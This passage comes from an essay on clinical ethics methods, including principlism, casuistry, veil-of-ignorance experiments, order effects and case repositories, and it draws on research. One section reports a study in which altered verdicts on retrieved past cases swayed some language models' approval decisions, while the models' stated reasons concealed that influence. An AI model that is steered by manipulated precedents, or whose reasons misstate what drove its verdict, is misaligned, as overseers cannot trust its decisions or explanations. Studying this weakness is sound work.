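The number of possible conflicts grows quickly, however. If each of *n* features favours one patient or the other, and the two patients are interchangeable, the features can conflict in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. That is 3 conflicts for three features, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. Varying the size of a difference, such as how many years younger one patient is, adds more. Researchers therefore have to ask about a small sample and use the model to predict the answers for the rest. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also doubt that the features have fixed weights that can be added up. Many people count having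 five children as a reason to give a patient the kidney, but they might not if the patient had been convicted of abusing children.

Ignorance, confusion and bias each need their own correction. Researchers can detect ignorance by giving people more information, and confusion by giving them simpler cases. They can reduce bias by hiding features that nearly everyone agrees should not matter. This isn't enough if other features reveal the same information, as a postal code may reveal race and wealth, so researchers can also compare how often the model gives the kidney to black and white patients who are otherwise alike. If black patients got it 46% of the time and white patients 54%, the gap to remove would be 8 percentage points.

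The surgeon choosing a recipient at three in the morning could then compare his verdict with the model's prediction of what he would decide under better conditions. If they agree, he has some reason to be more confident, and if they don't, he has a reason to think again or call a colleague.

This is a sensible design, but it is mostly a proposal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested all the corrections, and they don't report whether doctors who used such a model made better decisions. The benefit also depends on the corrections working, because a model trained on the surgeon's past choices would learn his prejudices along with his values. If he wrongly favoured patients who reminded him of his family, and nobody corrected for this, the model would reproduce those mistakes and make him more confident in them.

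The surgeon could check for this by recording his verdict before he sees each prediction and then writing down why he accepted or rejected it. If he trusts the model only when it agrees with him, he is using it as an excuse. Some critics also worry that doctors who rely on such a model will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is exaggerated. A hospital could test whether this is happening by having doctors judge practice cases without the model every few months.

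### Partiality

John Rawls proposed a more direct remedy for self-interest, the "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles for a society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that many people regard the result as fair because nobody could tilt the choice in their own favour.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this kind of reasoning on single decisions. They used the footbridge dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a policy for self-driving cars. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they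 would selfishly want to happen. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, and not pushing a 1 in 6 chance. They then judged the ordinary version. In all four cases, people who did the exercise first were more likely to favour the option that did the most good overall.

The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions as well as impartiality, so the researchers ran further experiments to separate their effects. In one, with 735 participants, a self-driving car could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which is impartial because it gives each of the ten people equal weight. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance, which requires the same kind of thinking but isn't impartial. The first group was more willing to have the car sacrifice its passenger, which is good evidence that the odds people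 imagined made the difference.

These experiments showed that the exercise moves people in a utilitarian direction, but not that it removes bias. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing whether it does. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and staff are already preparing him for it when a 25-year-old arrives moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants were asked whether it was morally acceptable to give it to the younger patient.

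Half of them first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. If the older one got the ventilator, they could expect an average of 7.5 more years of life (half of 15), and if the younger one did, 27.5 (half of 55). In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 participants after exclusions, the exercise raised the proportion who accepted giving it to the younger patient from 53% to 61%. The average hides a large difference between age groups:

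| Participant's age | Accepted without the exercise | Accepted after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The oldest and youngest groups were 33 points apart without the exercise and equal after it. Participants' own ages shouldn't affect who deserves a ventilator, so the closing of this gap is fairly good evidence of improvement, even if no one knows the right answer. It also counts against the idea that the exercise only supplied excuses. If it had, each group would have found better arguments for its own side, and the gap would have stayed the same or widened.

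The result for older people is less precise than it appears in the table, because only 37 people over 60 did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. If we include those who failed, acceptance in this age group rose from 33% to 55%, which is still a large change.

It is harder to tell whether the exercise removed anything besides self-interest. Someone who thinks the first patient has a claim to the ventilator because staff are already preparing him for it may feel that a choice between two gambles leaves out that claim. Participants seem to have kept some such concern, since 77% wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator when choosing selfishly, but only 61% then called giving it to him morally acceptable.

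In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. This seems too strong. The exercise describes each option by its outcomes and odds, so it is unsurprising that people pay more attention to outcomes just after doing it. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues are more cautious and say that their data can't settle the moral question. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that people often take Rawls's veil to favour whoever is worst off, and that philosophers disagree about which health policy one would choose behind it. The ventilator case doesn't separate these views, because dying at 25 is both the worst result and the one that wastes the most years.

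What people choose behind the veil also depends on which lottery they imagine, as the experiment with the car showed. The doctors treating the girl who refuses blood could ask what rule about refusals they would want if they didn't know their own religion. The chance of being a Jehovah's Witness will hardly affect their choice if they imagine being a random member of the public, since that chance is small, but it will matter a great deal if they imagine being equally likely to be a Witness or not. Both lotteries hide who they are, so the doctors can't use the veil to decide which lottery is fair.

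A hospital that adopts the exercise should therefore try it on decisions that favour different people. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues point out that saving the most life can mean giving some vaccines to older people first, because the disease is more dangerous to them. Staff in their thirties who used the veil for ventilators but found reasons not to use it for vaccines would be using it as an excuse.

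### The order and wording of cases

Even trained ethicists may need tools like these. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed the other groups'.

Their larger follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested the effect of expertise under favourable conditions. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two trolley cases. In one, a person saves five people by flipping a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar towards someone else. In the other, the person saves the five by pushing someone, or dropping them through a trapdoor, into the boxcar's path.

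People who read the switch case first rated its badness at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 among those who had already read about pushing or dropping. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch case came first, 24% rated flipping the switch and pushing as equally bad, compared with 45% when it came second.

The researchers then asked everyone about disasters that threatened hundreds of lives. In one, 800 people were expected to die of a disease. A safe programme would save 200 for certain, while a risky one had a 1 in 4 chance of saving everybody and otherwise saved nobody. Both would save 200 on average. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the wording was about how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the wording was about how many would die. The figures for the other academics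 were 43% and 83%.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds versus 49 for the first trolley case), but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who specialized in ethics did no better. Of these 99 people, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equally bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second.

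Ninety-eight seconds is little time to reflect, since a considered judgment may take weeks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise wouldn't be swayed. Participants may also have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make choosing the safe programme reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts probably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, yet still showed the effect. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that such effects influence philosophers, though ethicists seem slightly less prone than laypeople to some other biases.

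This matters especially for casuistry, because a casuist judges a case just after reading others. A committee that reads about the four-year-old before the girl may see her as an older child, and one that starts with the 40-year-old may see her as a young adult. Telling the members to be careful probably won't prevent this. It would be better to give each half of the committee the cases in a different order, have the members vote privately, and compare the results. If the two halves' majorities disagree about transfusing, the members should reread all the cases and vote again.

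Randomizing the order is a good way to find the problem, but it doesn't show which order led to the better judgment. Reading about pushing first might mislead people, or it might alert them to a real similarity. Averaging the two halves is a reasonable compromise only if the committee has no evidence either way.

Order effects may also spread from verdicts to principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other, as if some had chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. The evidence is mixed, because the larger study did not replicate this result (59% and 62%). Still, any committee can test for the effect by having members write down their principles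 before and after reading the cases. If the principles shift in the direction the case order favours, the members are probably rationalizing.

### Forgotten cases

Casuistry also depends on remembering the right cases, so a written collection would help. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to build one to guide AI systems, using legal advice as their example. They started with 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops where 20 legal experts said which facts would affect their answers. For a question about a mobile game that sold its users' data, one such fact was whether any users were children. A language model then wrote new versions of each case by changing one fact at a time. The team planned to have members of the public judge which answers were appropriate and fix any versions that made no sense.

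A hospital could build a collection of cases in the same way. It might start with one real refusal of blood, ask doctors and chaplains which facts mattered, and write versions in which the patient was 12, 14, 16 and 18. Comparing people's verdicts would show the age at which their judgments changed, which is much more informative than one case about a four-year-old and another about an adult. Feng and colleagues did not test whether a collection made people's answers more accurate.

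In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared past cases with written rules as guides for deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and for rating how toxic social media posts were by the standards of two demographic groups. In their method, a program first finds past cases similar in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply, and the verdict follows from the precedents.

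In four of the five groups, past cases led to significantly more accurate decisions than written rules did. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 for language models. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the group itself would decide, so the study shows that cases can convey a community's standards better than rules can. It doesn't show that those standards are good. Deciding whether to remove a rude comment is also much simpler than deciding whether to override a patient's wishes.

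The improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding. When people could read the past cases, choose the relevant ones and then decide freely, they did not do significantly better than people with written rules. Perhaps many of them chose precedents and then gave the verdict they would have given anyway. A committee can check for this by recording both the verdict its chosen precedents imply and the one it gives. If the two often differ and nobody can explain why, the committee is not using the precedents to decide.

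Even language models guided by cases still need principles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models with judges, who often find that several rules fit the precedents equally well and have to choose among them by appealing to values such as justice. Developers can guide models by written principles, as Anthropic does with its "constitution", or by cases, and Caputo thinks developers using either approach can learn from how lawyers combine the two.

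### When a stored verdict is wrong

The danger of binding precedents is that some may be mistaken. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured how mistaken precedents affect language models. They showed the models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, each with a written policy and three past cases almost identical to the request. Then they changed only the recorded verdicts.

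Changing the recorded verdicts on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. The effect was much smaller when the past cases were versions of a different request under the same policy. Three of the six other models also followed the recorded verdicts. The larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no sign of doing so overall.

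Yao and colleagues also had three people judge some of the requests independently. DeepSeek agreed with them 20.5 points more often when the recorded verdicts matched their answer, and 18.6 points less often when the verdicts contradicted it. If the verdicts in a collection are right with probability *r*, the expected gain is

20.5*r* − 18.6(1 − *r*)

which is positive when *r* is above about 0.48. So on these figures, even a mediocre collection would help DeepSeek with borderline cases. These were cases where DeepSeek was close to guessing, however, and a better judge has more to lose. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the human answer 95% of the time without any past cases. Showing it similar cases with correct verdicts lowered its agreement by 15 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 20.

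The reason seems to be that the facts of a past case can push a new verdict in the opposite direction from that case's outcome. When the researchers removed the recorded verdicts, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests next to past cases that clearly deserved approval than next to cases that clearly didn't. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. That complaint looks trivial next to those of guests who had no water at all. The experiment couldn't show whether the models were drawing a sensible distinction or raising their standard for approval without good reason.

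Nobody has shown that people reading about patients react the same way, but it seems likely enough to guard against. The committee might retrieve the case of a calm and articulate 40-year-old as a precedent for respecting the girl's refusal, but the comparison could make her look childish, which would count against respecting it. The committee could reduce this risk by judging her case once before looking at any precedents, and by always retrieving cases from both sides. It may also need to compare the cases one feature at a time. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, found that a more structured comparison of invented credit card applications beat a single prompt only when the new application had many relevant features.

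Wrong precedents are hard to notice because they rarely appear in the reasons that people or models give. DeepSeek approved the hot water refund in all six attempts when it saw three weaker claims labeled "approve", and its stated reason was that an advertised amenity did not work. When it saw three stronger claims with no labels, it refused all six times and called the same problem a minor inconvenience. Both reasons cite the policy and sound sensible, so a manager who read only one of them could not tell that the past cases had decided the verdict. The manager can find out by running the case again with different precedents. A committee can do something similar by giving two groups of members the same case with different precedents and comparing their verdicts before reading their reasons.

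## What to do when method and judgment disagree

A committee that has used all these tools can still reach two answers to the same case. Principlism may support one verdict and casuistry the other, or both may support a verdict that the members still think is wrong after reconsidering it.

### Whether there are really two methods

Checking one method against the other is useful only if they make different mistakes. In 1998 the philosopher Mark Kuczewski argued that principlism and casuistry are virtually identical if practical wisdom fills the gaps left by their rules. Both analyse cases with moderately general rules, such as the rule that doctors should respect a patient's refusal. Where these rules leave gaps, principlists have to judge which rule weighs more, while casuists have to judge which similarities matter.

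Paul Cudney argued in 2014 that principlism and casuistry differ significantly, but not where people usually think. In his view, even the casuistry of Jonsen and Toulmin's 1988 book isn't radically different from recent principlism. Principlists now accept that moral knowledge includes an ability to recognize what matters in a situation. Critics usually raise the problem of hidden principles only against casuists, but principlists face it too, because they need some way to tell that a principle applies and can't keep appealing to further principles. The remaining difference seems to be what moral understanding rests on. Jonsen and Toulmin base it on particular cases, while Beauchamp and Childress base it on general norms that all morally serious people share.

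Cudney may well be right about the foundations, but Kuczewski's point matters more for cross-checking. If the same committee supplies the judgment in both methods, a member who underrates teenagers' convictions will do so in both, whatever the methods' founders believed about the basis of morality.

A committee could make the methods more distinct by using each in a purer form. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics* describes Norbert Paulo's recommendation that principlists rely mainly on deduction and casuists mainly on precedent. Hall (2016), in *Casuística y principialismo*, suggests that careless principlists are too rigid and ignore personal circumstances that should have changed the verdict, while careless casuists are too lax and make allowances for details that don't matter. If this is right, the methods share fewer errors than Kuczewski's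 argument suggests, but Hall hasn't counted the errors.

### How much agreement is worth

If each method is right in 75% of two-option cases and their errors are independent, both will be right in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and both wrong in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). They will therefore agree in 62.5% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 90% of the time (56.25 ÷ 62.5).

If method and judgment are both wrong in 15% of cases, and each alone is wrong in another 10%, both are right in the remaining 65%. They agree in 80% of cases, but are right in only about 81% of those (65 ÷ 80).

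| Cases where both are wrong | Cases where they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.25% (independent errors) | 62.5% | 90% |
| 15% | 80% | 81% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% |

For methods of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that a verdict is right. A committee whose principles and precedents nearly always support the same verdict should suspect that it is in effect using one method.

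Saarni, Braunack-Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Different methods for ethical analysis in health technology assessment*, cross-checked four methods, including principlism and casuistry, by having different researchers apply them to the ethics of surgery for severe obesity.

The casuist, Gert Jan van der Wilt, tested the idea that society shouldn't pay to treat conditions that people are responsible for. He compared obesity with easier cases. Most people would rescue someone from drowning even if that person had knowingly taken a huge risk, and would treat someone who had taken an overdose. He found little support for the idea, so he saw no moral problem with publicly funding the surgery. The principlist, Annette Braunack-Mayer, concentrated on justice. She thought that patients' needs and their capacity to benefit both favoured funding, and that personal responsibility gave weaker grounds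 for limiting it, because genes, childhood and social position also affect people's weight.

Principlism and casuistry both favoured funding the surgery, and so did the other two methods. Saarni and colleagues say this doesn't prove that different methods converge. One agreement is weak evidence, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The researchers also relied on the same searches of the medical literature. If the studies they found had exaggerated the benefits of surgery, both verdicts could have been wrong for the same reason.

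When the methods disagree on a two-option case, one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, the committee has no reason to prefer either. If tests have shown that one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, the more accurate one will be right in about 63% of their disagreements (0.24 ÷ 0.38). That is a reason to follow it when there is no time for anything else.

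With more time, the committee can look for the cause of the disagreement. Hall points out that different people can reach different verdicts with the same method, so an apparent conflict between methods may be a disagreement between people. To check, two groups can each work through the case using both methods. If the two methods agree within each group but the groups reach different verdicts, the groups probably disagree about what matters. If both groups reach one verdict using principles and another using cases, one of the methods has probably left something out, and the members can compare their notes to find it.

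### When a verdict seems wrong

Arras describes a patient, Mr. Jones, who has HIV and tuberculosis that resists several drugs. He keeps leaving his hospital room to wander the corridors and the lobby, where he could give others a potentially fatal infection. Suppose a committee weighs his freedom against other people's safety and decides that the hospital may lock him in, but a nurse who knows him well has thought about it calmly and is sure that this would be wrong.

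The staff have to decide tonight whether to follow the committee's verdict or override it, but they can decide later whether to revise the method, the nurse's judgment or neither. Keeping the two decisions separate helps, because someone can reasonably follow a verdict once without being convinced by it.

The nurse has good reason to follow the method if it has done well on similar cases and her judgment is of a kind that often goes wrong. For example, she may have grown fond of Mr. Jones, or be thinking about the patient she sees every day and not about visitors she will never meet. Her judgment is also less trustworthy if it changes when a colleague describes the same facts in different words.

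The case for overriding the committee's verdict is good if she can name a fact that the committee didn't consider. Arras complains that short case descriptions like this one tell readers little about how patients see their illness and treatment. In this version, nobody has asked Mr. Jones why he keeps leaving. If he only wants to telephone his sister, a phone in his room would be better than a lock on the door. A new fact is better evidence than a strong feeling because other people can check it. The committee can also work through the case again with the new fact, and often the two verdicts will then agree, so no override will be needed.

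Unfamiliar cases are harder, because they give people reason to distrust both the judgment and the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of contracts for surrogate motherhood, where the technology was so new that people's moral perceptions were unreliable. But a method that worked well on older cases may be no more reliable. If the staff can't tell which to trust, it seems best to choose the option that is easier to reverse while they find out more.

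*In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* applies reflective equilibrium to organizations, which can respond to a conflict by changing either their stance on the case or their principle. Repeated overrides in the same direction and the same kind of case are a much better reason to change a method than a single override, since any heuristic will sometimes fail. METHAD's designers had this sort of evidence when their program kept recommending treatment for competent patients who had refused it. A hospital that revises its method should also run the new version on past cases to check whether fixing one kind of mistake has introduced another.

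The best reason for someone to revise a judgment is that it conflicts with another they hold more firmly. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) illustrates this with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if doing so ruins a new suit. Many also think they may spend spare money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. They might defend the difference by saying that the drowning child is nearby, but few believe on reflection that distance matters in itself. They might then say that many other people could help the starving child. Singer responds by imagining that other people are standing around the pond and doing nothing. Anyone who still feels obliged to save the drowning child has to find another difference between the cases or give up one of the two judgments.

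The nurse can test her own judgment the same way, by asking whether she would let Mr. Jones wander if her father were a patient on the same corridor.

### Hare's two levels

Reconsidering every principle in every case would be exhausting, so people also need a rule for when to reconsider them. R. M. Hare's answer was to divide moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have come to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they consider every relevant detail and choose the act with the best consequences. *Moral Thinking and Common Morality* (Campbell, 2021) sets out and extends this account. Hare imagined ideally informed "archangels", who would always think critically, and "proles", who can't think critically at all and have to rely on sound principles and good dispositions. Real people resemble both to some degree.

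On this view, people should rely on everyday principles in familiar situations, because they already know what usually works, and in emergencies, because they have no time for anything else. They should think critically when they have enough time and understand the case well. Most cases fit neither description perfectly, and in these people can keep their principles and use critical thinking to narrow them or settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that settling such conflicts by intuition would be "viciously circular", because the principles came from intuition.

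Critical thinking also determines which principles people should learn. Hare would choose them by how good and bad their effects are and how likely the relevant cases are to occur, so a principle can be worth having even if it gives the wrong answer in rare cases. Campbell argues that Beauchamp and Childress's four principles meet this standard and can serve as the intuitive level.

Even when a principle has exceptions, people should depart from it only if they can recognize those exceptions reliably enough. Suppose a doctor has a principle against lying to patients. A lie does 5 units of good in a genuine exception and 1 unit of harm in a case that only looks like one. If one in ten apparent exceptions is genuine, ten lies would do 5 units of good and 9 of harm, so she should stick to her principle every time. If half are genuine, ten lies would do 25 units of good and 5 of harm, so she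 should trust her judgment. She should also ask a colleague before making any exception that benefits herself, because people are good at persuading themselves that what suits them is right.

Bernard Williams objected that nobody can combine the two levels. A doctor who keeps a promise to a dying patient sees keeping it as something she owes him. If she also sees her sense of obligation as a device for producing good results, she may stop feeling it. Campbell replies that, according to some psychologists, people already switch between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He adds Derek Parfit's argument that, by consequentialism's own standard, people should have whatever motives are best.

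The psychological evidence suggests that people can switch between the two levels, but not that they switch at the right times. A hospital can partly avoid Williams's problem by assigning the levels to different people or occasions. Staff can treat the rule against lying as binding on the ward, and a committee can review the rule once a year. People also don't have to be consequentialists to use Hare's scheme. They can use the critical level to seek the ideal judgment instead of the best consequences, and the advice about when to use it stays much the same.

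### Whether the method adds anything

All this gives judgment the last word, which invites a serious objection. If people follow a method when they agree with it and override it when they don't, they always reach the verdict they would have reached without it, so they gain nothing by using it.

*The four principles* describes a study in which Landau and Osmo asked Israeli social workers about twelve ethical principles. Protecting life came first for 45% of them, but the social workers gave the principles different importance from case to case, with no consistent pattern. They may have been responding sensibly to the details of each case, as principlists would advise, or they may have been citing whichever principle suited the verdict they already preferred.

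However, the objection assumes that using a method leaves a person's judgment unchanged. A writer who is free to reject a spell-checker's suggestions can still make fewer errors with it than without it. Suppose that a doctor is right in 80 out of 100 cases with two options each, that her method is right in 75, and that their errors are independent. We would expect them to disagree in 35 cases, with the doctor right in 20 and the method in 15. If each disagreement makes her think again, she might correct 9 of her 15 mistakes and wrongly abandon 4 of her 20 correct verdicts. She would then be right in 85 cases, even though she made the final decision in all 100.

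The numbers are invented, so the reply depends on whether methods really give people good reasons to think again. They might do so, for example, by raising considerations that people have missed. *The four principles* also describes a study by Herbert and colleagues, who asked medical students to list the ethical issues in several cases and marked the lists against a standard. The students recognized some issues, but their lists were often narrow, with many issues of the same type. A set of principles that covers different types could help with that, though the study doesn't show that longer lists would have led the students to better verdicts.

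A method can also expose inconsistency. The casuistic analysis of obesity surgery showed that a health service that refused to pay for "self-inflicted" conditions would need a new justification for treating sports injuries and many lung cancers. Someone who had thought only about obesity might never have noticed this. After finding such an inconsistency, we still have to work out which judgment to change.

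The third benefit is that other people can see and check the exceptions. Suppose a hospital has a rule to respect refusals by competent patients, and has recorded 12 overrides in five years. If 10 of those 12 patients had a history of mental illness, though such patients made only a fifth of all refusals, the hospital has something to investigate even if nobody knows the right verdict in any of the cases. Without the rule, there would be no exceptions to count. This seems the best of the three replies because it doesn't rely on the person who made the judgment to notice what is wrong with it, though it works only if someone reads the records.

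These replies refute the claim that a method adds nothing whenever people can overrule it, but they don't show that every user would benefit. A doctor who always returns to her first verdict and never writes down why gains nothing from the method. Someone with exceptionally good judgment might even do worse with it. If she were right 95% of the time and the method 75%, their verdicts would differ in about 28 cases out of 100, and she would be right in about 24 of those. Unless she could tell which 4 were her mistakes, reconsidering would probably do more harm than good.

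### Weights that neither method supplies

If principlism and casuistry disagree about the girl who refuses blood, the cause is probably how the considerations are weighted. The verdict from principles depends on how much her survival counts against her refusal, and the verdict from cases depends on how much it matters that she is under 18. Neither method supplies these weights. Braus quotes Beauchamp and Childress's view that no general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified set of norms for health care, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that their own framework leaves some conflicts unresolved. Lysdahl and colleagues note that casuistry may depend on subjective analogies and intuitive judgments about the case.

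Suppose a committee's principles favour respecting a refusal of transfusion by a patient under 18, while its comparison with settled cases favours giving her the transfusion. The members may discover that they gave her refusal nearly full weight when applying the principles, because she understands the risk, but counted her age heavily against her when comparing cases. They need to decide whether being under 18 makes a refusal count for less even when the patient is as mature as an adult, and then use the same answer in both methods. The two verdicts will probably then agree, but this would be no evidence that the verdict is right, because the members would have produced the agreement by making the weights match.

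They would learn more from a second group that chose its weights without seeing theirs. If that group reached the opposite verdict from the same facts, reworking the case by either method would probably not settle the matter. The doctors might then have to ask a court to decide.
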